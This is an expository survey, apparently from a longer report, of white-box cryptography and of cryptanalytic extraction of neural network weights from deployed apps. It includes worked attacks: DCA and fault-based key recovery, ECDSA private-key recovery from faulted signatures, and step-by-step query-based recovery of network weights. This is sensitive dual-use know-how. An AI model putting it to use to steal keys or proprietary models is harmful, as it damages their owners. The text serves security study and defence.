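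A program can resist key extraction without being one-way, which means that an attacker cannot recover a whole message from its encrypted form. An extreme example is a "cipher" that ignores its key and returns the message unchanged. Nobody can extract the key, because the code does not contain it, but everyone can read the messages. One-wayness is also a limited goal, because a one-way program can still reveal part of a message. Alpirez Bock and colleagues describe a program that encrypts half of each message with a well-hidden key and the other half with a key in plain view, so an attacker can read only the second half.

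Incompressibility depends on a size limit *λ* and an error rate *δ*. The attacker wins by producing a program smaller than *λ* that disagrees with the original on at most a fraction *δ* of inputs. For a 10-gigabyte program with *λ* set to 5 gigabytes and *δ* to 1 per cent, an attacker would win with a 3-gigabyte version that is right on 99.5 per cent of inputs. Incompressibility differs from one-wayness, since a public-key encryption program is one-way but can be so small that copying it is trivial.

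Traceability is about identifying customers who leak their programs. Each customer receives a slightly different version, and some combine their versions into a pirate program. They succeed if it works well enough and the company's tracing procedure fails to identify any of them. For example, the company could build in wrong answers to a few secret test inputs. With four customers and four test inputs, customer 1's program fails on all four inputs, customer 2's on inputs 2 to 4, customer 3's on inputs 3 and 4, and customer 4's only on input 4. A pirate copy that is right on input 2 and wrong on input 3 must come from customer 3.

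If customers 2 and 4 work together, the change from right to wrong should still occur at input 2 or input 4, which identifies one of them. The company can find the change by repeatedly halving the range, which takes only about twenty steps for a million customers. The method works only if the compiler hides the errors so that customers cannot find or repair them, which Delerablée and colleagues assume. Tracing happens only after a leak, so for a stolen model it would identify the customer but not recover the weights.

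### Copying the program instead of the key

A thief who can't extract the key can still copy the whole program, an attack called code lifting. The 770-kilobyte AES tables are small enough to email, and on another machine they decrypt exactly what the key would.

Alpirez Bock and colleagues give an example in which resistance to key extraction protects very little. It uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, whose key owner can derive a modified key that works on every input except one. A company could ship the modified key together with the one missing output. The program would then compute the entire function, and the security of the puncturable function would guarantee that nobody could recover the original key. This requires no obfuscation, but anyone who copies the program can compute everything that the company can.

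Chow and colleagues knew about code lifting. They argued that an attacker who keeps using one compromised machine does limited damage, and that a company could combine their method with techniques that tie software to a particular device. External encodings help, but a thief can get around them by also copying the part of the app that removes *G*.

### Ciphers built on large tables

One response to code lifting is to make the program too large to pass on easily. Cryptographers have designed ciphers for this purpose, such as SPACE, SPNbox and WhiteBlock. The company generates a large table from a short master key and gives customers only the table. Its own servers can compute each entry from the master key when needed.

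As a simplified example, suppose the company uses AES with a secret master key to compute a 13-byte entry for every 24-bit number. The table of 2<sup>24</sup> entries takes up 218 megabytes. To encrypt a 16-byte block, the program uses three of its bytes as an index, looks up the entry and xors it into the other 13 bytes. It then rotates the block by three bytes and repeats the process, 128 times in all.

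The table in this design contains only AES outputs for known inputs, so an attacker who could work out the master key from it could also break AES with black-box access. The master key is therefore safe under the standard assumption that AES resists such attacks. This is much better than hiding an AES key in AES code, because the master key never enters the customer's device in any form.

The argument about size is less certain. A thief who shares only a quarter of the table can encrypt a block only if all 128 lookups fall within that quarter, which has a probability of (1/4)<sup>128</sup>, or 2<sup>−256</sup>. But if the thief leaves out 1 per cent of the table, the copy still works for about 28 per cent of blocks. These figures assume that the cipher's lookups are independent random draws. Anyone with the table can also run the steps backwards and decrypt, so the design is not one-way.

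Delerablée and colleagues proved incompressibility for a different design, which raises numbers to a power modulo a product of two primes. If the product is 33 (3 × 11), the remainders of a number's powers repeat after 20 steps, provided the number shares no factor with 33. For example, 2^3 and 2^23 both leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 33. The company can therefore replace the exponent 3 with 20,000,003 without changing the result. Someone who knows the number 20 can shorten the exponent again, but when the primes are hundreds of digits long, finding the corresponding number is believed to be infeasible.

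They prove that no efficient attacker can turn the program into a much smaller one that gives the same results. The proof assumes that nobody can find how soon the powers of a random group element repeat, a problem closely related to factoring. It also assumes that the smaller program is "algebraic", meaning that it computes its output only by multiplying together the group elements it receives. The program is also one-way under the usual assumption behind RSA encryption. But it is very slow. A one-gigabyte program would contain an exponent of eight billion bits, so each encryption would take about eight billion squarings.

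Later schemes need only one-way permutations, which are easy to apply but hard to reverse. Alpirez Bock and colleagues describe one that uses a very large key to produce an authentication tag for each message and a separate small key to encrypt the message. A thief cannot create valid messages without the large key, but anyone who has the program can read the small key in its code and decrypt the messages.

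Agrawal and colleagues know of no company that uses incompressible programs in practice. The programs' size also makes them harder to distribute to paying customers, and commercial apps usually need standard ciphers such as AES. The approach fits best where a company ships a physical device containing the table, while a pirate would have to send the table over the internet. The table's size would do little to deter someone already prepared to copy a 600-megabyte model.

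### Binding a program to one device

Alpirez Bock and colleagues define device binding for a phone whose secure hardware contains a secret master key. The company derives a subkey from the master key and builds it into the encryption program, together with the cipher key. Encrypting a message then involves three steps:

1. The program derives a query from the message and sends it to the hardware.
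2. The hardware uses its master key to compute a response.
3. The program checks the response with its subkey and encrypts the message only if the response is correct.

An attacker who intercepts a response can use it with a copied program, but only for the same message, because every message produces a different query. The query must also hide the message.

In the formal definition, the attacker has the program, can obtain hardware responses to chosen queries, and can see subkeys made for other programs. The attacker then submits pairs of messages and receives the encryption of one message from each pair, always the first or always the second. The program is secure if no efficient attacker can tell whether the first or second messages were encrypted with probability noticeably above one half. The attacker may not use hardware responses for the messages in the pairs, since these would make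 the task trivial. The definition also requires that the attacker cannot forge valid encrypted messages.

Alpirez Bock and colleagues achieved device binding for payment apps, assuming that iO exists and that the phone's hardware can securely compute a puncturable pseudorandom function. Their method works with any secure cipher. They also showed that without binding, no compiler can protect every secure cipher. Their contrived counterexample, inspired by the impossibility proof for virtual black-box obfuscation, is a cipher that treats each message as a possible program and runs it on secret test messages. If the program encrypts them correctly, the cipher adds its own key to the output. Anyone who has an unbound white-box version can submit it as the message and receive the key. A bound version fails the test because it does not work without the hardware's responses.

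Agrawal and colleagues replaced iO with token-based obfuscation, which can be built if the learning-with-errors problem, one of the assumptions behind iO, is hard. The obfuscated program runs only on inputs for which someone has issued a token, and reveals nothing except its size and its outputs on those inputs. If the phone's secure hardware issues the tokens, the program depends on that hardware. The company can compile one program for all customers instead of one for each phone. But every phone then holds the same secret for making tokens, so an attacker who breaks into one phone's secure hardware can defeat the hardware binding on all of them. Agrawal and colleagues also give a version with a separate secret for each phone, but its proof needs iO.

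Commercial apps use a simpler method. The phone's secure hardware signs each encrypted input with a private key, and the white-box program uses the matching public key to check the signature and recover the input before decrypting it. This works only if an attacker cannot separate the signature check from the decryption. Existing products rely on practical obfuscation to prevent that separation and have no proof that it does.

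Binding suits payment apps better than shipped models. An attacker who uses malware to steal a payment app wants to run it away from its owner's phone, which binding prevents. Someone who installs the tutoring app to steal its model already has the phone the program is bound to. They can let the program decrypt the model and then copy the weights from memory.

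## How white-box implementations have been broken

Chow and colleagues expected their AES tables to protect a key for a limited time, and the tables lasted two years. In 2004, Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi published an attack that extracts the key in about 2<sup>30</sup> steps, which takes roughly a second at a billion steps per second. Their attack requires a detailed understanding of the tables, but later attackers found methods that require very little understanding of them.

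### Taking apart a whole round

Wang explains in *On the Practical Security of White-Box Cryptography* (2020) that the tables hide the key only from someone who studies them one at a time. Billet and colleagues therefore treat all the tables that process four bytes in one round as a single function. The encodings between these tables cancel, which leaves an ordinary AES round with encoded input and output bytes.

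Without the encodings, each output byte would be the xor of four contributions, one from each input byte. The attacker fixes three input bytes, runs through all 256 values of the fourth and records the encoded outputs, or labels. Then they change one of the fixed bytes and repeat the run. This change xors all 256 true outputs with the same unknown constant *d*. If an input value that gave label 90 in the first run gives label 17 in the second, the true values behind 90 and 17 differ by *d*.

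The attacker repeats this with other changes until every possible *d* is covered, and then knows how xor acts on the labels. This determines the encoding up to an affine transformation (a linear transformation followed by an xor with a constant). Only about 2<sup>70</sup> of the 256! (about 2<sup>1684</sup>) possible relabellings of a byte are affine.

The same analysis of the previous round reduces the input-side encodings to affine ones. The S-box between the affine encodings is public and very far from affine, so few combinations of encodings and key bytes fit the observed function, and the attacker can find them by solving equations. The attacker can then calculate the AES key from one complete round key, because the key expansion is reversible. External encodings don't prevent the attack, since it needs only the inner rounds.

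In 2013, Lepoint, Rivain and colleagues reduced the work required to 2<sup>22</sup> steps, about four million. They also showed that a later design by Karroumi, meant to resist the 2004 attack, was equivalent to the original.

Other designers added random perturbations or dummy rounds, with no more success. In *WBSLT*, Shi, Gao and colleagues searched the literature from 2002 to 2025 and found 11 papers with concrete white-box designs for AES and similar ciphers; attackers had extracted keys from the designs in all 11. Wang thinks the designs failed because they alternate layers of substitutions with layers of affine transformations, and cryptanalysts had known since 2001 how to decompose short stacks of such layers. The early white-box community was small and spent years rediscovering this.

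### Correlating memory with guesses

An attacker using algebraic methods has to know what each table does. A company could therefore force attackers to spend weeks on reverse engineering first by slightly changing a published design, keeping the change secret and obfuscating the code. In 2015 and 2016, two teams, one including Sanfelix and the other including Bos, independently showed how to attack an implementation without that reverse engineering.

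Differential computation analysis (DCA) adapts a smart-card attack that measures power consumption. The attacker runs the program on many inputs and records the values it reads from and writes to memory. For each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, the attacker predicts one bit that the cipher would compute along the way. If the guess is right, some recorded value usually correlates with the prediction, even though the recorded values are encoded.

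A small example is a cipher that works on four-bit values. Its public S-box turns the numbers 0 to 15 into 12, 5, 6, 11, 9, 0, 10, 13, 3, 14, 15, 8, 4, 7, 1 and 2. The program computes *S*(*x* xor *k*) with a secret key *k*, relabels the result with a secret encoding and stores the label. The attacker runs the program on all 16 inputs and writes down a 1 whenever the stored label is 8 or more. For each guess at *k*, they also compute *S*(*x* xor *k*) and write down a 1 whenever the result is 8 or more.

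They compare the two lists using the correlation coefficient

*r* = Σ(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *p̄*)(*m<sub>i</sub>* − *m̄*) / √(Σ(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *p̄*)<sup>2</sup> · Σ(*m<sub>i</sub>* − *m̄*)<sup>2</sup>)

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the prediction for run *i*, *m<sub>i</sub>* is the recorded bit, and *p̄* and *m̄* are the averages. When both lists contain equally many zeros and ones, as here, *r* is simply the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of runs.

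| | Bits for inputs 0 to 15 | Agreements | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded from memory | 1100 0111 0000 1101 | – | – |
| Predicted for *k* = 0 | 1001 1011 0111 0000 | 6 | −0.25 |
| Predicted for *k* = 1 | 0110 0111 1011 0000 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted for *k* = 5 | 0111 0110 0000 1011 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Predicted for *k* = 6 | 1110 0110 0000 1101 | 14 | 0.75 |

Each of the other twelve guesses also agrees on 6, 8 or 10 inputs, so the key is 6. The attacker finds the key without learning the encoding.

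This encoding is unlucky, because it gives almost all large values large labels. But even with a randomly chosen four-bit encoding, the correlation between a given true bit and a given label bit is exactly zero only 38 per cent of the time, and it is 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative, 13 per cent of the time. The attacker can test every predicted bit against every recorded bit and needs only one strongly correlated pair. They don't need to know where in memory to look, because they can calculate *r* at every position and take the guess with the highest peak.

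DCA changed the field because it made the secrecy of the design much less valuable. Wang points out that the attacker only has to watch memory, without understanding or altering the program, so DCA breaks white-box implementations even with a weaker attacker than the one they were built to resist. Alpirez Bock and colleagues conclude that a perfect white-box implementation would have to resist all existing and future side-channel and fault attacks. Smart-card researchers had been collecting such attacks for two decades, and memory recordings lack the noise that makes power measurements difficult.

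A DCA attacker needs unencoded inputs or outputs to make predictions, so unknown external encodings on both the input and the output hinder the attack. Designers also suggested eight-bit encodings instead of four-bit ones, but Wang shows that DCA can break some of these too, and that a related collision-based attack needs far fewer recordings. Long computations are a more practical obstacle. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022), in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, calculate that recording a single 64-bit register throughout a three-second run at 3 gigahertz would produce 72 gigabytes of data.

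### Comparing right and wrong answers

In a fault attack, the attacker runs the program twice on the same input, corrupts a value during the second run and compares the two outputs. Quarkslab's *Differential fault analysis on white-box AES implementations* reports that Sanfelix, Mune and de Haas broke public white-box challenges this way soon after DCA had broken them.

For AES, a useful fault changes one byte just before the column mixing in the ninth of the ten rounds. The mixing spreads the error to four bytes, and because the last round has no column mixing, exactly four output bytes are wrong. The attacker guesses the four bytes of the last round key that affect them, undoes the last round for the correct and faulty outputs, and computes the difference between the results. A one-byte error can produce only 4 × 255 = 1,020 of the 2<sup>32</sup> possible four-byte differences. About 1,020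 of the 2<sup>32</sup> guesses remain possible after the first fault, and a second fault usually leaves only the right one.

Two faults for each of the four groups of bytes make eight in total. *Design de cryptographie white box* (Hubain and Teuwen, 2016) gives the same figure and adds that the analysis takes a few seconds and that an attacker can inject the faults blindly. The attacker only needs to be able to repeat an input and see the unencoded output.

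White-box implementations of signatures are even more fragile. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the signer has a private key *d* and picks a fresh secret number *k* for each message. The signature is a number *r* derived from *k* and a number *s* satisfying *sk* = *e* + *rd*, where *e* is a fingerprint of the message. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed public number. Since a white-box attacker can switch off outside randomness, the program has to calculate *k* from the message, so signing the same message twice uses the same *k*.

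Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 17 and *e* is 4. The correct signature is *r* = 7 and *s* = 13. The attacker repeats the run, corrupts *r* so that it becomes 2, and gets *s* = 16. This gives two equations with two unknowns:

- 13*k* = 4 + 7*d*
- 16*k* = 4 + 2*d*

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3*k* = −5*d*, which is the same as 12*d* when numbers wrap around at 17, so *k* = 4*d*. Then 13*k* is 52*d*, which wraps around to *d*, and the first equation becomes *d* = 4 + 7*d*, so *d* = 5. Real ECDSA keys have 256 bits, but the calculation is the same and takes no noticeable time.

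### Masks, dummy operations and the replies to them

Designers turned to the defences smart-card makers had used. Masking splits each sensitive bit into several shares whose xor equals the bit. With three shares, the program might store a 1 as 0, 1, 0 in one run and as 1, 1, 1 in the next, so no single share correlates with the bit. Shuffling changes the order of independent operations from run to run and can add dummy operations, so a given position in the recording does not always hold the same value.

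Masking and shuffling both need random numbers, which the program again has to calculate from its input. Wang shows that if these numbers meet certain conditions, the two defences are enough to stop basic DCA, which examines one recorded value at a time.

An attacker can instead combine several recorded values, which Wang calls higher-order DCA. The number of combinations to try rises steeply with the number of shares. If five shares are somewhere among 1,000 recorded values, there are about 8 trillion sets of five to try. Linear decoding analysis avoids this search. For each key guess, the attacker checks whether some fixed selection of the recorded bits has an xor equal to the predicted bit in every run. This means solving a system of linear equations, which takes on the order of a billion steps for 1,000 unknowns, however many shares there are. With enough runs, the equations for a wrong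 guess almost never have a solution.

In 2018, Biryukov and Udovenko responded with non-linear masking. For example, a program can store a bit *v* as three bits *a*, *b* and *c* such that *v* = (*a* and *b*) xor *c*. No xor of the stored bits always equals *v*, as their definition of non-linear masking requires. But *c* equals *v* unless *a* and *b* are both 1, so the two match three quarters of the time, and ordinary DCA can detect that. They proposed combining linear and non-linear masking, and conjectured that the combination would resist both attacks.

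Wang, Goubin and Rivain also found an attack on this combination. They recorded the values and which ones each operation used. Shares of the same secret have to appear in the same calculations, so an attacker can follow these connections to find them and has far fewer sets of values to try.

Fault attacks call for a different defence. Lee and Kim (2019), in *Table Redundancy Method for Protecting against Differential Fault Analysis*, propose building redundancy into the lookup tables. They observe that a white-box attacker, who can modify any part of the program, can easily bypass the more obvious defence of computing everything twice and releasing the answer only if the results match.

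### The WhibOx contests

Attackers have publicly tested secret designs in four WhibOx contests. WhibOx Contest's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017) explains that the contest was held because companies were developing their own secret designs, since nobody knew how to build one with a sound scientific basis. Designers submit the source code of a program containing a key, and anyone can download it and try to recover the key. Neither side has to explain its methods. An entry's score grows roughly with the square of the time it remains unbroken.

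| Edition | Task | Limits on the program | Entries | Outcome | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 20 MB, 1 second | 94 | All broken | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 20 MB, 1 second | 27 | 24 broken by the deadline, 3 afterwards | Past the deadline |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 20 MB, 3 seconds | 97 | All broken | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 50 MB, 10 seconds | At least 47 | All broken | Under 15 days |

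In 2017, attackers submitted 877 correct keys for the 94 entries. Treff (2019) reports in *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* that one entry was invalid. Goubin, Paillier and colleagues (2018) report in *How to Reveal the Secrets of an Obscure White-Box Implementation* that 86 per cent of the entries were broken in less than a day. The five strongest lasted 28, 12, 11, 10 and 8 days. Carmer, Malozemoff and Raykova, whose iO experiments appeared earlier, were on the team that came fifth.

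Biryukov and Udovenko built the winning entry, and only Goubin and colleagues broke it. The program was about 28 megabytes of code built around a private interpreter. It ran 4,096 AES computations side by side, three real and the rest with fake keys. After removing the interpreter and isolating one real computation, the attackers had a circuit of about 600,000 logic gates. They cut it to 280,000 by deleting gates that always gave the same result, duplicated others or only added pseudorandom noise. They then graphed the connections between gates, found clusters that corresponded to individual S-boxes, and recovered the key by linear decoding. Most of this was manual reverse engineering, which they had not needed for weaker entries because simpler automated attacks worked on those.

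The 2019 edition rewarded small and fast programs and gave bonus points to attackers who could decrypt a message without finding the key (WhibOx Contest, 2019). Three entries, all by Biryukov and Udovenko, were unbroken at the deadline. They had survived for at least 20 days, since submissions closed on 1 August and attacks on 21 August. Wang, Goubin and Rivain broke one of them after the contest. About a month after the deadline, two teams, one of which was Wang and Rivain, had broken the other two. Wang later used the three programs to demonstrate the attack that follows the connections between values.

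ECDSA proved much harder to protect. Barbu and colleagues report that 37 attacking teams took part in 2021, and the WhibOx Contest (2021) credits the most prolific team with 92 breaks. Many entries failed for simple reasons. Barbu and colleagues broke 32 per cent by recording the numbers that the program passed to a standard arithmetic library. In 60 per cent, they found two messages for which the program chose the same *k*, which reveals the private key. They also report that fault attacks worked on 78 per cent. *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures*, another study of the same entries, proposes masking the sensitive numbers to prevent or hinder fault attacks.

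Attackers must have broken every entry in the WhibOx Contest (2024), each in under 15 days, because the winner earned only 224 points. Under WhibOx Contest's *Competition Rules*, an entry earns at least the square of the number of days it survives, so an unbroken entry would have stood for at least 24 days and earned at least 576 points. The improvement over 35 hours may partly reflect looser limits, which allowed programs to be more than twice as large and take three times as long to run.

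### Proposals since 2025

Charlès and Udovenko (2025), in *Haystack ciphers*, try to define precisely what designers of countermeasures should aim for. They model a countermeasure as an encryption scheme that hides a sensitive value among the many values in the program's memory, like a needle in a haystack. Cryptographers already have standard tests for encryption. In one, the attacker chooses messages and tries to tell their encryptions apart. In a stronger one, the attacker can also submit altered ciphertexts and see what comes out.

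Charlès and Udovenko show that the first test corresponds closely to resistance against attacks on recorded values, and the second to resistance against faults. They do not offer a scheme that passes, though they consider one plausible but not yet clearly achieved. Passing would be only a minimum requirement, because the model covers automated attacks but not an expert who reverse-engineers the program. They also found new fault attacks on protections borrowed from hardware.

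Shi and colleagues presented a complete design, WBSLT, in February 2026. Algebraic attackers begin by isolating the tables of one round, so WBSLT blurs the boundaries between rounds. When two four-bit values have to be xored, a WBSLT table combines only two bits of each and leaves the rest to the next table, whereas an earlier design would combine all four at once. By Shi and colleagues' count, an attacker has to treat 50 layers of substitutions and affine transformations as one block in their AES version, compared with 5 in earlier designs.

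The WBSLT paper defines security against key extraction and unauthorised decryption by an attacker with full control, but it does not prove that WBSLT achieves either. It acknowledges that no formal proof exists for any scheme of this type and argues instead from resistance to known attacks. The count of 50 layers shows that one known method no longer applies, but it does not set a minimum effort for every attacker. DCA and fault attacks do not require finding the round boundaries. WBSLT relies on masking, shuffling and external encodings to resist them, and masking and shuffling have a poor record. The optimised tables take up 9.78 megabytes and encrypt 0.18 to 3.29 megabytes per second, depending on the device. The tutoring company's 600-megabyte model would take between three minutes and almost an hour to encrypt.

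*On the Fault Injection Security of White-box Ciphers* (Alam, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack on the large-table ciphers designed to resist code lifting. Malware changes a limited number of table entries but leaves the program's sequence of steps alone. This weakens the cipher, rather than revealing the key, so that someone who intercepts the encrypted messages can read them more easily. The malware therefore never has to send stolen data out through a firewall.

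If this attacker can change up to a quarter of the entries, choosing which ones and what to write there, they recover a message encrypted with SPACE or Galaxy with a probability of 1 in 256. WEM, which transforms the whole block in each round instead of one part at a time, remained highly secure in every case Alam and colleagues analysed. They also propose a software check that detects changed entries with high probability. Like device binding, this work matters more for payment apps than for the tutoring app.

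### Products on the market

Companies rarely publish their white-box designs, but researchers have broken some of them. Wang reports that DCA and fault analysis defeated several industrial products that combined early white-box techniques with code obfuscation.

*How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) documents a larger failure in a system very similar to an encrypted model in an app. Companies that design parts of computer chips sell the designs as files encrypted under an industry standard, IEEE 1735. The customer's design software has to decrypt the files, so it contains the key, which some vendors protected with white-box cryptography. The researchers recovered the private keys from the tools of six vendors, including Intel and Xilinx, and broke all three of the white-box implementations among their case studies. With the keys, they could decrypt, modify and re-encrypt any design protected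 for those tools.

According to Wang, the industry usually replies that a secret design only has to slow attackers down until the company replaces its keys and code, an argument that resembles the case for code obfuscation. *Unboxing the White-Box* (Sanfelix and colleagues, 2015) likewise presents white-box cryptography as one of several layers, alongside measures that stop attackers from inspecting or changing the program.

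The contests test the first half of this argument quite directly, because the entrants kept their designs secret. Secrecy gained most of them less than a day. A few experts gained weeks by forcing attackers to reverse-engineer the program by hand. A commercial product might last longer than a contest entry, since its attackers don't receive the source code and have to get past the other layers first. But the contest attackers were competing only for points and, in the later editions, a few hundred dollars, and they worked before AI agents made it cheap to reverse-engineer small programs.

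Here too, regular renewal helps only where secrets expire. A broadcaster that changes its keys and white-box code every week could tolerate an implementation that takes 28 days to break. Renewal would not help the chip designers, because their customers keep the old files.

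## Recovering a network from its answers

All the attacks described so far start from the program. Suppose the tutoring company could hide its code perfectly, in the sense of virtual black-box obfuscation, so that the phone's owner learned nothing beyond the app's answers. That would protect a good cipher's key, because cryptographers design ciphers so that inputs and outputs reveal practically nothing about it, but neural networks are not designed to hide their weights this way. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated a network as a cipher with its weights as the key, and attacked it with chosen inputs. They note that their setting includes obfuscated models that a company makes public.

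Such an attacker can aim for an exact or an approximate copy. Exact extraction means recovering weights that compute the same function as the original. Because computers round numbers, Carlini and colleagues allow two tolerances. Networks *f* and *g* are (*ε*, *δ*)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if, for a random input *x* from that set,

Pr[|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ *ε*] ≥ 1 − *δ*

With *ε* = 0.001 and *δ* = 0.01, for example, the two outputs differ by at most 0.001 on at least 99 per cent of inputs. Approximate extraction means training a surrogate model that performs about as well as the original, whatever its weights are.

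### A network with one neuron

Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron:

*f*(*x*) = 2·ReLU(3*x* − 6) + 1

An attacker who knows this form but none of the numbers submits 0, 1, 3 and 4, and gets back 1, 1, 7 and 13. The first two answers lie on a flat line at height 1 and the last two on the line 6*x* − 11. These lines meet at *x* = 2, so the output bends there and its slope rises from 0 to 6.

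The 6 is the product of the neuron's incoming weight, 3, and its outgoing weight, 2. No query can show how it splits into these factors, because 6·ReLU(*x* − 2) + 1 and ReLU(6*x* − 12) + 1 give the same answer as *f* for every *x*. This freedom to rescale a ReLU neuron, mentioned earlier, is called the scaling symmetry, and it holds for any positive factor. Layers with several neurons also have a permutation symmetry, since two neurons can swap places if they take their weights with them. A layer of 256 neurons has 256!, or about 2<sup>1684</sup>, equivalent orders. Neither symmetry bothers a thief, who can use any of the equivalent networks. (Designers of some protections use the same symmetries to disguise weights.)

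The neuron's sign does matter. ReLU(3*x* − 6) is active to the right of 2 and ReLU(6 − 3*x*) to the left, yet both produce the same bend:

2·ReLU(3*x* − 6) + 1 = 2·ReLU(6 − 3*x*) + 6*x* − 11

In a larger network, the other neurons add a sloping line that the attacker does not know yet. The bend alone is then consistent with either sign for the neuron, so the attacker has to find the sign some other way.

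### One layer at a time

With two inputs, the network might be *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2·ReLU(3*x* − 4*y* − 6) + 1. Its output bends along the line where 3*x* − 4*y* = 6. Any input at which a neuron is exactly on the point of switching is a critical point, and (2, 0) is one. From there, the attacker takes a step of 0.1 in some direction and another in the opposite direction, adds the two answers, and subtracts twice the answer at the critical point:

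- Changing only *x* gives 1.6 + 1 − 2 = 0.6.
- Changing only *y* gives 1 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.8.
- Increasing or decreasing both together gives 1 + 1.2 − 2 = 0.2.

The first two results show that the incoming weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. If they had the same sign, the third result would be 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. It is instead the difference between 0.6 and 0.8, so the signs are opposite and the weights are proportional to 3 and −4. The neuron's input is zero at (2, 0), which gives the bias. In a network with more neurons, the others do not affect this calculation, because a small enough step does not switch any of them on or off.

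Carlini and colleagues turned this into an attack on networks with several layers:

1. The attacker moves along random lines through the space of inputs and finds critical points by looking for changes in slope.
2. At each critical point, they measure the ratios of the neuron's weights as above.
3. They keep the ratios that turn up repeatedly. Two critical points of the same first-layer neuron give the same ratios, while those of deeper neurons give inconsistent ones.
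4. They work out the neurons' signs.
5. They can now calculate the first layer's output for any input, so they treat the second layer as the first layer of a smaller network and start again.

The second layer is harder to recover than the first because the attacker cannot set its inputs freely. On average, half of the first layer's neurons output zero at any given point, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to combine information from several critical points to recover each second-layer neuron's weights. Errors also grow between layers. An error of 10<sup>−6</sup> in the first layer can become 10<sup>−4</sup> in the second, which is enough to ruin the recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues therefore remeasured each recovered layer more precisely before moving to the next.

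Their largest target was a network for recognising handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Their deepest target had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters. In general, they had to find the signs in a deeper layer by trying every combination, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2<sup>256</sup> combinations.

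### Deeper networks and labels alone

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found the signs without this search. At a critical point, they choose a tiny change to the input that affects the target neuron much more than its neighbours, and apply it in both directions. The neuron passes the change on only when it is active, so the direction that changes the output more is usually the active one. Other neurons can make a single test give the wrong result, so the researchers repeat it at 200 critical points and take the majority result. They recovered the signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1,249,802 parameters in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

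That experiment assumed that the attacker already had every neuron's weights apart from the sign, so it did not extract the network from scratch. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the existing method for recovering those weights failed beyond the third hidden layer. In deeper layers, its equations often did not determine all the unknowns, and it misclassified bends from later layers as bends in the layer under attack.

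After fixing both problems, Liu and colleagues carried out the first complete attack whose running time grows only polynomially. The networks they attacked had eight hidden layers with only eight neurons in each. The larger network, a classifier of small colour photographs with about 25,000 parameters, took roughly 930 million queries and 19.5 hours. The attack recovered 99.9 per cent of the weights that could influence the output. For 27 per cent of the inputs in the tested range, however, the answer depended on at least one missing weight. For the rest, the copy's relative error was at most 0.04 per cent. On a network with 16 neurons per layer, the attack could not get past the seventh layer.

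More queries would not recover all the missing weights. The method can measure the weight from neuron A to neuron B only at critical points of B where A is active. If no such points exist, it cannot recover the weight, although the weight may affect the answer for other inputs.

All of these attacks use the network's raw output scores, but many apps show only a label, such as "dog" or "car". The attack in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) follows the boundary between two labels instead. This boundary is flat as long as no neuron switches, and usually changes direction where one does. An attacker who follows it can therefore find critical points from labels alone. The attack recovered 935,370 parameters from a network with four hidden layers, whereas the previous label-only attack had worked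 on networks with at most four neurons.

The result probably depends on that network's shape. Liu and colleagues note that the network's fourth layer is much narrower than the three before it, which avoids the difficulties they found in deep layers. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that the necessary switches become exponentially harder to observe as networks get deeper, so the attack does not always run in polynomial time.

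### From image classifiers to transformers

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption for image networks. These networks slide small filters across the picture, so a neuron's weights are zero outside the patch its filter covers. The pattern of zeros in the recovered weights reveals the filter's size and how far it moves at each step. The attack recovered the exact architecture of every model tested, from either scores or labels.

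Language models rarely use plain ReLUs. Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU have no sharp bend to search for, and in 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov considered piecewise linearity the only assumption essential to their attack. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, have since presented an attack that covers GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and several others. Kurian and Aysu proposed a training method as a defence against extraction, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports an attack that defeats it.

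A language model is mostly a stack of transformer blocks, each of which mixes information between positions in the text (attention) and then applies a small feed-forward network. The most relevant result for language models is from December 2026, when Zheng, Chen and Dong extracted one complete block with up to 1,049,088 parameters in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*.

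The attention step and the feed-forward network are hard to separate because the attacker sees only their combined effect. Zheng and colleagues begin with very simple sequences, for which the attention step reduces to multiplication by one matrix, so they can recover that matrix and then the feed-forward network. For other sequences, they also submit a copy with the sign of every number reversed. Attention scores come from multiplying two vectors, so the minus signs cancel and the scores stay the same, while the attention step's output changes sign. The two answers depend on the same unknown vector and are usually enough to calculate it. The recovered weights are again correct only up to symmetry, because attention uses some of its matrices only as products, and many pairs of matrices have the same product.

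At the largest size, the attack needed fewer than half as many queries as there were parameters. This is possible because each answer is a list of 256 numbers. The copy's relative error was at most 2.2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> when the block calculated with 64-bit numbers, and 0.8 per cent with BF16, a 16-bit format.

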